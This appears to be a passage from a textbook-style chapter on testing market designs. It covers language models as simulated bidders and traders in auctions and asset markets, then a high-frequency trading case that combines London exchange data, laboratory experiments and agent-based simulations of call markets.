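Zhu and colleagues also tested 20 additions or changes to the prompt in second-price auctions, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Values ranged from $0 to $49, and with the standard wording, bids differed from the bidder's value by $3.20 on average. This error fell to $1.29 when the prompt included an explanation of what happens after a winning and a losing bid, and rose to $4.71 when it included an instruction to be risk-averse. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because only four models were tested, but the auction was the same throughout.

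Stronger models bid better but could still be sensitive to wording. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid their exact value. Claude Sonnet 5 did too, until Zhu and colleagues described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Its average error then rose to $8.70, because many of its answers mistook the auction for a first-price auction and correctly derived the equilibrium for that format. Shah and colleagues report that a similar description had no reliable effect on people's bids in an earlier experiment. The wording of the prompt is therefore another thing to vary when testing a simulated conclusion.

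### Two reasons to simulate with language models

Some researchers want language models to stand in for people, while others want to study markets in which these models actually trade. The same result can be a failure for one purpose and a useful finding for the other. If a model bids exactly its value in a second-price auction, it is a poor substitute for students, who tend to overbid, but the result is informative for a platform whose customers use that model to bid.

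The first purpose requires a comparison with human data. Human data are irrelevant to the second, which requires the model, prompt and computing limits that real traders use.

### Size, direction and order of errors

Shah and colleagues tested whether language models make the same mistakes as people. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small model Llama-3-8B, and GPT-5-mini, which does extra reasoning before it answers. All five date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

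Published auction experiments rarely include every bid, so Shah and colleagues rebuilt the human benchmarks from summary figures. If a study reported that half its subjects bid their value, 40 per cent bid more and 10 per cent bid less, they generated artificial bids in those proportions and matched the typical amount of overbidding. They then varied the uncertain settings to get a range for each benchmark.

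They measure error as the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. If theory predicts bids of 40 and 60 and the actual bids are 44 and 54, the average distance is 5 and the error is 10 per cent. The table gives this error for auctions with private values. A clock auction is an English auction in which the price rises in fixed steps. "Related" values have a component that all bidders share. A dash marks cells with fewer than 30 usable bids.

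| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Clock, exits hidden, related values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Clock, exits visible, related values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

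The models failed the test of size. None fell within the human range in more than two of the five auctions.

Most models also erred in the opposite direction from people. In second-price auctions with independent values, about 92 per cent of people's errors were overbids, while 81 per cent of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were underbids. Only Claude's errors were usually overbids, as people's were. With related values, GPT-4o's error was similar in size to people's (10.7 per cent against 9.3), but GPT-4o mostly bid too little, while people mostly bid too much.

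The three larger models without extra reasoning passed the test of order. Like people, they made bigger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions, and smaller errors with a clock than with sealed bids wherever there were enough data. GPT-4o's ranking of the five auctions agreed with the human ranking on eight of the ten pairs, but a random ranking would do at least that well about 12 per cent of the time. The agreement was stable when Shah and colleagues resampled the bids, but resampling doesn't make up for having only five auctions.

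GPT-5-mini came closest to equilibrium, which made it a poor guide to how people bid. Its errors with private values were too small to rank meaningfully, and a designer relying on it would conclude that people find first-price auctions as easy as second-price ones. In the clock auctions, it stated the best strategy instead of going through the price steps, so its answers contained no usable bids. Llama-3-8B made large errors and ranked the sealed-bid auctions in the opposite order from people.

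### The right order for the wrong reason

A bidder who ignores the payment rule can also pass the test of order. Suppose three bidders always bid 85 per cent of their value. Their bids are 15 per cent below the correct bid in a second-price auction and 27.5 per cent above it in a first-price auction, where the correct bid is two-thirds of value. Bidding any fixed share above 80 per cent produces a larger error in the first-price auction, and GPT-4o's average shares were 82 and 88 per cent. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the same things are difficult for GPT-4o as for people.

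A simulation that puts the errors in the right order isn't necessarily suitable for comparing revenue either. With three bidders and values of up to 100, the highest value averages 75 and the second-highest 50. If each bidder bids GPT-4o's average share of its value, the first-price rule raises 61.5 and the second-price rule 44. Equilibrium bidding would raise 50 under both. People tend to bid above their value in second-price auctions, so they would pay more than 50 there. Shah and colleagues advise against using these models to predict revenue. They suggest using several models to screen designs cheaply, then testing the best ones on people.

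They tried this approach on two results from earlier studies. One was that people bid more truthfully in a sealed second-price auction when the instructions describe the bid as an automatic exit price on a rising clock. The same description cut GPT-4o's error from 11.8 to 6.2 per cent and Claude's from 8.1 to 7.1, but raised Gemini's from 5.0 to 9.3. Shah and colleagues explain the increase by noting that Gemini was already the most truthful of the three. That could explain why Gemini did not improve, but not why its error nearly doubled.

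The second trial imitated eBay, where bidders often wait until the last moment. In 63 per cent of simulated auctions with a fixed closing time, the winner placed the decisive bid in the last period. When late bids extended the auction, only 7 per cent ended that way. Researchers found a difference in the same direction when they compared eBay with early Amazon auctions, which used extensions. But that comparison is well known and probably appears in the training data, so reproducing it is weaker evidence than predicting an unpublished result. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) similarly argues that approximate agreement on tasks already studied cannot guarantee valid results on new ones.

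### Too little variety

People given the same instructions bid in many different ways, and language models tend not to reproduce this variety. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to set reserve prices between 0 and 100 for second-price auctions. Each model played 40 sellers with the ages, genders and fields of study of real subjects. The standard deviation of reserve prices was 23 among people and between 8 and 12 among the models. Repeating the experiment gave nearly identical results, so more runs would not have supplied the missing variety.

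They then showed each model the first 30 rounds of one person's decisions and asked it to continue in the same way. This reduced the largest gap between the simulated and human distributions from 62 to 31 percentage points. The method also requires human data, which researchers had hoped to do without.

Language models do not always reproduce even the direction of an effect found in people. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine business experiments with 11 models, including two experiments on auctions. In one, human sellers set higher reserve prices when there were more bidders. In the other, people bid less in first-price auctions if they learned how much they could have saved when they won, as well as what they had missed when they lost. Five of the 11 models reproduced each result. Across the nine experiments, larger models usually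 did better, but experiments in which several people respond to one another were harder to reproduce. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) likewise found that some models reproduced the direction of human results while others exaggerated or distorted their size.

### Smith's market with language models

In a double auction, traders respond to one another continually. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, published by Pawel Struski and three co-authors in September 2026, reran Smith's 1962 double auction with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with an equilibrium of six trades at $2.00. Each round allowed up to 300 turns, and on each turn the software invited a randomly chosen trader to make an offer. The table compares averages over ten runs with the results of Smith's human session, using Smith's coefficient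 of convergence to measure price dispersion.

| Traders | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 | Trades, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 11.8% | 3.5% | – | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 79% | 91% | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 83% | 72% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 47% | 67% | 3.5 |

No group of models converged fully, and the smallest model came closest. Stronger models have appeared since, but these results give no reason to expect them to trade more like people.

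GPT-5.4 lost surplus mainly because its traders improved their offers one cent at a time and seldom accepted a price until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. If the gap before each trade is a dollar, closing it takes about 100 turns, so only three trades fit in a round. The models were told that orders were capped but not what the cap was, so they had less reason to hurry than traders who can see a clock. Struski and colleagues accept that more turns might have produced more trades, but argue that slow convergence is itself a drawback.

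Their human benchmark, a single session from Smith's paper, is also a high standard. By its fifth round, GPT-5.4-mini had higher efficiency and lower price dispersion than the MobLab classroom markets had on average, although most of those students had little practice. The markets differ too much for a precise comparison, but these results do not show that this model trades worse than people in general.

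### The same traders under five sets of rules

Chupilkin tested how much the trading rules matter by changing them in the eight-trader market while keeping values, costs and the common instructions the same. The table shows efficiency in per cent, averaged over ten markets of five periods for each model.

| Rules | All models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
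| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bargaining in pairs | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

Gemini was perfect in the call market but the worst of the four models in the double auction, while Claude did better in the double auction than in the call market. A ranking of models under one set of rules is therefore a poor guide to how they would perform under another. The side that posted prices received little of the surplus, with buyers getting 83.7 per cent when sellers posted and 14.3 per cent when buyers posted.

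Part of the difference in results between the rules would remain even if traders were perfectly truthful. In the bargaining market, the software paired buyers and sellers at random, and each side made one proposal. If every pair that could gain from trading had traded, the average surplus would have been 101.25 out of 120, or 84.4 per cent. About half of the 32-point gap between the call market and bargaining is therefore due to random pairing, and the rest to the models' proposals. Gemini's 81.0 per cent in bargaining was close to the best possible.

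The two studies' double auctions also allowed different numbers of turns. Each of Chupilkin's traders had one turn per period to accept an offer, post one or pass, while Struski and colleagues' traders shared up to 300 turns. More turns help random traders, but they also let language models haggle by the cent for longer. This may be why GPT-5 reached 89.1 per cent in Chupilkin's double auction while GPT-5.4 never averaged more than 67 per cent in any round of the longer one. The models and values also differed, so this explanation should be tested by running one model with both turn limits. Chupilkin had no human traders for comparison, so the results show how sensitive these models are to rules, but not whether people would be equally sensitive.

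### Bubbles in asset markets

Buyers in an asset market can resell, and people in laboratory markets often push prices far above what the asset is worth. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, gave traders cash that earned 5 per cent interest per period and shares that paid an average dividend of 0.7. A share was worth 14, because 14 in cash also earned 0.7 per period, and the experimenters bought shares back at that price after 30 periods.

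In 19 human markets, the average price was typically about 21 units away from 14. In markets where every trader was a copy of the same model, the typical distance ranged from 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.1 with GPT-3.5. Prices among GPT-4o traders also stayed close to 14. Grok-2 and Mistral Large traders produced small bubbles that burst, prices among GPT-3.5 traders rose without crashing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traders priced the shares too low. No model produced a bubble close to the size of the human ones, and Henning and colleagues advise against using such markets to imitate or pilot human markets.

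The absence of bubbles in the earlier study does not hold for language models in general. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran nearly the same market for 20 periods with 14 newer models, and some markets produced bubbles. The traders based their forecasts heavily on recent price changes and sold winning shares while holding on to losing ones, as human investors tend to. Changing the prompt to encourage or discourage these habits made the bubbles larger or smaller.

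Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a different design in which 15 models forecast prices instead of trading. Six forecasters took part in each market, and the price was

(average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05.

The asset was worth 60, since a forecast of 60 gives a price of 63/1.05 = 60. But if all six forecast 200, the price is 193, so an inflated forecast is nearly correct. In Henning and colleagues' study, by contrast, traders could profit by selling overpriced shares, and they knew the shares would be redeemed at 14.

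Some of the 15 models produced price bubbles like those in markets with human traders, while the most advanced settled on a price of 60. When Saxena and colleagues mixed models, runs of the same market ranged from stable prices to repeated bubbles. Advanced models sometimes started following trends when other models did, which could raise their profits and make prices less stable. Simulating a market with copies of a single model can therefore miss instability that appears when real traders use several different ones.

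### When the program is the trader

Advertising platforms often show bidders the estimated chance of winning at each bid. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, gave six small reasoning models a private value and a list of possible bids with these chances, and asked them for the bid with the highest expected profit. Suppose the value is 100 and the winner pays their bid. If bids of 50, 60 and 70 win 50, 70 and 80 per cent of the time, their expected profits are 25, 28 and 24, so the best bid is 60.

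With one exception, the models rarely got the arithmetic wrong. More often, they ranked the best bid first in their written reasoning but gave a different bid as their final answer, frequently the highest on the list. In one set of trials based on eBay prices, Khaleti and colleagues fixed the reasoning at 768 tokens, or pieces of text. Wrong answers then cost the bidders 7 to 17 per cent of the profit they would have earned with a simple calculator. When allowed to stop at any point up to 4,096 tokens, five of the models closed 91 to 100 per cent of the gap between bidding without reasoning and using the calculator.

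A platform that wants to know how such programs will affect its auctions therefore has to simulate them with the limits their owners set. If it allows 4,096 tokens when its customers pay for 768, it will underestimate how often the programs bid too high.

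## Combining the three methods: the case of high-speed trading

When programs trade, the result can depend on how fast they are as well as what they bid. On a continuous exchange, an order that arrives even a few millionths of a second before an identical one gets the trade, so trading firms spend heavily on being first. Researchers have used all three methods to study whether this race for speed harms other traders, and whether call markets held many times a second would help.

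### Why a fair race still costs investors

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the rules of continuous trading. Their argument has five steps:

1. A market maker posts a bid slightly below a share's value and an ask slightly above it, and earns half the gap on each trade with an investor.
2. Public news changes the value. All the trading firms see it at the same moment, so nobody has inside information.
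3. The market maker tries to cancel the old orders while other firms try to trade against them, which traders call sniping. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so somebody has to be first.
4. There are many snipers and one market maker, so the market maker usually loses the race. To cover the losses, the market maker widens the gap between bid and ask, and investors pay more to trade.
5. A firm that is slower than the rest loses every race, so they all pay for speed. Once they are equally fast, none has gained an advantage.

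Suppose a share is worth 100 pence, news moves its value up or down by 4, and three investors trade between one piece of news and the next. The market maker bids 99 and asks 101, earning 3 from the investors. When the value jumps to 104, a sniper who buys at the old ask of 101 gains 3. With one market maker and five snipers, all equally fast, the market maker cancels in time once in six, so its expected loss is 2.5 and its expected profit is 0.5. Each sniper also expects to gain 0.5. If speed costs each firm 0.5 over the same period, all six break even, and the 3 pence from investors covers all their spending on speed.

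Budish and colleagues propose holding a call auction every tenth of a second. If news arrives between auctions, the market maker normally has time to replace its old orders before the next one. Being faster by δ helps only when news arrives so close to the auction that fast firms can react in time but slow ones cannot. If auctions are τ apart, this is true of a fraction δ/τ of news. A lead of ten millionths of a second would therefore matter for one piece of news in 10,000. Even then, snipers who reach the same auction have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards the new value.

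### Races in the London exchange's messages

Ordinary market data show who won a race but not who lost. A sniper who arrives too late makes no trade, and a market maker who cancels too late changes nothing in the order book. But the exchange stores their messages and its replies that they were too late. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used nine weeks of these messages from the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015, covering the shares in the FTSE 350 index.

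Shares in the 100 largest companies each had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for 22 per cent of trading volume. That figure rose to 44 per cent under the broadest definition the researchers tried, which allowed up to three thousandths of a second between messages.

Winning an average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. Together, though, profits from races came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of 1 per cent) of the trading outside them, or 53 pence per £10,000 traded. The effective spread, the usual measure of trading cost, was a little over £3 on the same amount. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ending the races would lower the effective spread by 17 per cent, and they estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in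 the world's stock markets.

Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. They made about 80 per cent of the trades against standing orders in races, but had posted only 42 per cent of the orders filled in those trades. The fastest firms therefore often traded against slower ones, as well as racing one another.

The number of races and the profits from them come directly from the messages and later prices. The 17 per cent saving also requires a model in which market makers who no longer fear sniping pass the whole benefit on to investors. As in structural estimation, researchers have to assume how traders choose their prices. The worldwide figure also depends on nine weeks in London being a fair guide to other markets.

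Like other field records, the messages leave out traders' values, so nobody can compute lost surplus from them. If a seller values a share at 95 and a sniper buys it for 101 just after its value to others has risen to 104, the seller gains 6 but misses another 3. The sniper's profit is a transfer from the seller. Surplus is lost when firms spend money to win such transfers, or when higher trading costs deter investors from trading, and neither appears in the messages. The messages also don't show how the same firms would behave in a call market.

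### A race that people can take part in

Aldrich and López Vargas (2019), in *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, compared the two kinds of market at the University of California, Santa Cruz. People cannot react in millionths of a second, so the subjects acted more like managers of trading firms, choosing a role while a program traded for them. They could be market makers, who set the gap between bid and ask, or snipers, or they could stay out. They could switch at any time. The program's messages took half a second, or a tenth of a second if the subject was paying for speed. Programmed investors arrived at random to buy or sell.

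The experiment had 24 markets of six people each. Half traded continuously, and half used a call market every three seconds. Each group played eight four-minute periods under one of three settings, which varied how often the value changed, how often investors arrived and how much speed cost. Subjects received $7 for taking part, plus their earnings from one randomly chosen period.

The table shows the average share of subjects in each role and the smallest gap that any market maker offered. The software did not allow gaps below 0.1.

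| Setting | Market | Market makers, % | Snipers, % | Paying for speed, % | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value changes seldom | Continuous | 54.0 | 31.0 | 56.1 | 0.23 |
| Value changes seldom | Call | 78.1 | 20.8 | 19.7 | 0.10 |
| Value changes often, few investors | Continuous | 30.2 | 58.1 | 69.0 | 0.68 |
| Value changes often, few investors | Call | 78.8 | 14.5 | 31.7 | 0.18 |
| Value changes often, many investors | Continuous | 40.1 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 0.71 |
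| Value changes often, many investors | Call | 72.9 | 14.0 | 20.7 | 0.15 |
| Theory, all settings | Continuous | 16.7 | 83.3 | 100 | 0.32 to 0.57 |
| Theory, all settings | Call | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all three settings, the call market had more market makers, fewer snipers, less spending on speed and a smaller gap. Budish and colleagues predicted these directions, but the proportions of market makers and snipers were some way from their equilibrium. Prices also stayed closer to the share's value in the call market. Each combination of setting and market had only four groups, so the directions of the differences are better established than their exact sizes.

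Some subjects may have paid for speed in the call market because it was still worth buying. The prediction that nobody would buy it requires the gain from speed to be smaller than its cost. Speed saved 0.4 seconds out of every three, so 13 per cent of changes in value came when only fast traders could respond. In the first setting, the value changed about every four seconds, by an average of 0.4 units. A lone fast sniper facing slow market makers with almost no gap could therefore gain about 0.13 × 0.4/4 = 0.013 units a second, while speed cost 0.010. In the other settings, the possible gain exceeded the cost by more. Speed would be worth far less with leads of a few millionths of a second and auctions a tenth of a second apart, so in this respect the experiment was a hard test of the call market.

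The experiment was an easier test in other ways. Everybody knew the share's value, and the software immediately bought back or resold each unit at that value. The programmed investors traded at any price and lost nothing by waiting for the next auction. The experiment could therefore show that call markets reduce sniping, but not whether the delay harms investors. The software also showed subjects in the call market how many others had chosen each role and bought speed, but this information was left out of the continuous market's main display by mistake. Aldrich and López Vargas consider the difference minor, and say the study tests the theory as much as it compares markets.

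### Would anyone go to the call market?

In the laboratory, the experimenters decided which market each group used. If an exchange opened a call market alongside existing markets, traders would choose for themselves. Wah, Hurd and Wellman (2015), in *Strategic Market Choice*, simulated that choice.

The model has 21 fast traders and 21 slow ones. The fast ones return to the market twice as often, so their orders are usually based on more recent news. Each trader commits to one market before trading starts and chooses how much to shade its orders. The researchers assigned other programmed traders to each market, because otherwise no trader would want to be the first to enter an empty one. They listed 12 combinations of market and bidding rule, then searched for equilibria in four environments.

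The search found 12 equilibria, each with all the fast and slow traders in the same market. It found equilibria with everyone in the call market in all four environments, and with everyone in the continuous market in all but the one with many programmed traders in both markets. A call market may therefore need a lot of trading before it can attract more.

Slow traders were generally better off in the call market, but traders as a whole were not always. The table shows average surplus in the second environment, which had one equilibrium of each kind.

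| Everyone's choice | Slow traders | Fast traders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous market | 5,887 | 15,355 | 21,242 |
| Call market | 6,353 | 14,697 | 21,050 |

Slow traders gained 8 per cent, fast traders lost 4 per cent, and total surplus fell by 1 per cent. In the third environment, slow traders earned 21 per cent more on average in the call-market equilibria, and total surplus also rose slightly. The case for a call market may therefore depend on whether a regulator wants to protect slow traders or raise total surplus.

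Wah and colleagues also found that fast traders followed slow traders into either market, because the fast traders profited from the slow traders' old orders. In the third environment, with the other slow traders split evenly between the two markets, the call market was a slow trader's best choice in 90 per cent of cases if all the fast traders were in the continuous market, and in 37 per cent if they were all in the call market.

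All these traders belong to the zero-intelligence family, and their strategies differ mainly in the range from which they draw their target gain. One strategy for the continuous market adds the greedy rule. The wording of this rule is ambiguous, and reading it differently reversed a conclusion in Wah and Wellman's model of split exchanges. The ambiguity should not matter here, because each trader uses only one exchange.

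Other limits of the trader family are more serious. No trader can hold back an order until just before the auction clears or change markets after a bad experience. Traders also don't race to cancel or snipe orders, because fast traders differ from slow ones only in returning more often. The simulation therefore tests a related harm, trading against out-of-date orders, but not the race Budish and colleagues described. Adding strategies that wait for the end of each auction would show whether slow traders keep their advantage in the call market.

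*Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* quotes the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reasons for considering market simulations too immature to guide its policy, including doubts about accuracy, data quality, validation and whether anyone can simulate unpredictable human behaviour. These are good reasons not to base a rule on a simulated surplus of 21,050, but weaker reasons to ignore a simulation that identifies what to test next, such as how much trading a new call market needs to keep operating. Other guides to policy are uncertain too. Uyeda (2024), then one of the agency's commissioners, warned that estimates of how such rules will affect markets are "fraught with uncertainties", and said the agency should keep re-examining them.

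### Comparing the answers

| | Field data | Laboratory | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How common are races, and how much are they worth? | Do people snipe less and buy less speed in a call market? | Would traders choose a call market over a continuous one? |
| Answer | About one a minute for each large London share; profits of 0.53 basis points of other trading | Yes, in all three settings | They might, but they might also all stay in the continuous market |
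| Main gap | Traders' values, and behaviour under a new rule | The cost of waiting | The race itself, and traders with better strategies |

All three methods support the view that fast traders can profit from other people's out-of-date orders on a continuous exchange, but their support is less independent than it looks. The laboratory experiment used the model of Budish and colleagues as its environment, and the London researchers, who included Budish, used the same theory to estimate the 17 per cent saving. If market makers in real markets set their prices differently, the experiment and the estimate could both be wrong in the same direction. The number of races and the profits do not depend on the theory.

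Evidence from Taiwan seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange's 2020 switch from frequent call markets to continuous trading. After the switch, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade, and their prices reflected information better. Large companies' prices improved only slightly. Faster traders took more of the gains, while individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

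The two sets of findings may be compatible. Taiwan had shortened the time between auctions from 25 seconds to five by 2014. An order that arrives at a random moment waits 2.5 seconds on average when auctions are held every five seconds, but only 0.05 seconds under the proposal of Budish and colleagues. The longer wait could easily cost more than sniping does, especially for shares that few people trade. The losses of individual investors after the switch are also what one would expect if continuous trading favours fast traders.

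Theory gives no single best interval. According to *Welfare and Optimal Trading Frequency in Dynamic Double Auctions*, markets should clear about as often as news arrives if the news is scheduled, but possibly far more often if it is not. Fast traders prefer the highest possible frequency, while slow traders tend to prefer a lower one. Haas, Khapko and Zoican (2016), in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions*, add that when auctions are very frequent, a fast trader is more likely to be alone in one, with no rival to push the price towards the new value.

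An exchange could settle much of this by randomly assigning shares to continuous trading, auctions every tenth of a second or auctions every second. It would need to keep the failed messages so that researchers could count races before and after the change. Suppose that, for unrelated reasons, the trading costs of individual shares change during the trial with a standard deviation of 1 basis point. With 100 shares in each group, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of √(2/100) = 0.14 basis points, so a saving of 0.53 basis points would be clear. With ten shares in each group, the standard error would be 0.45, and the same saving could easily be due to chance.

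Such a trial would still not measure surplus. A laboratory experiment could, by assigning human investors values that fall while they wait. It could also compare more than two kinds of market, which matters because call markets could beat continuous ones without being the best replacement. *Flow Markets* reports an experiment with another remedy, in which traders choose how many shares per second to buy or sell at each price. This design made trading easier than in a continuous double auction but did not significantly change efficiency.

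### An order of work

The case suggests an order in which to use the methods, with a point at which to stop or turn back at each step.

1. Write the argument as a chain of steps, and note what somebody could observe at each one. Stop if the conclusion depends on a step that no method could check.
2. Use field records to estimate the largest harm that the present rule could be causing. Stop if that is less than the cost of changing the rule.
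3. Test the new rule on people in a simple laboratory market. If it fails under conditions that should favour it, redesign it before going further.
4. Simulate what the laboratory was too small or too short to vary, such as the number of traders, their delays and their choice of market. Include the strategies that the laboratory subjects used. If one detail of a strategy reverses the result, stop simulating and find out from people or records which version is realistic.
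5. Try the rule on part of a real market, after deciding what to measure and how long to run the trial. End it early if trading costs rise beyond a limit set in advance, and extend the rule only if the expected benefit appears.

A quick simulation before the third step can help an experimenter choose settings. For example, if Aldrich and López Vargas had wanted speed to be worthless in their call market, a few lines of code would have shown that three seconds was too short an interval. But a simulation cannot replace the laboratory at that stage if nobody knows how people will respond to the new rule.

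Researchers studying high-speed trading have not completed the fourth step, because the main simulation of market choice leaves out the speed race. Taiwan provides some of the evidence for the fifth step, although its exchange changed the rule in the opposite direction and for all shares at once.

The second step is impossible when the market does not exist yet. The US Federal Communications Commission faced this problem before its first radio spectrum auctions in 1994. It was considering a new design by economists including Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, in which bidding on many licences stays open at the same time. No government had records of bidding under these rules.

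The main alternative was to sell the licences one after another. Suppose a company values two neighbouring licences at 100 together but only 20 each on their own. If it pays 60 for the first and the price of the second then reaches 50, it loses 10 overall if it buys the second and 40 if it stops. When both auctions are open at once, the company can watch the two prices rise and has a better chance of withdrawing in time. It may still end up with only one licence if nobody outbids it.

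Charles Plott and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology tested the designs on paid subjects with assigned values, so they could measure whether licences went to the bidders who valued them most. Simultaneous bidding did better than selling licences in sequence, and the results helped persuade the commission that the new design would work. The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten licences in 47 rounds for $617 million. It showed that real companies could use the rules, but not whether the licences had gone to the companies that valued them most.
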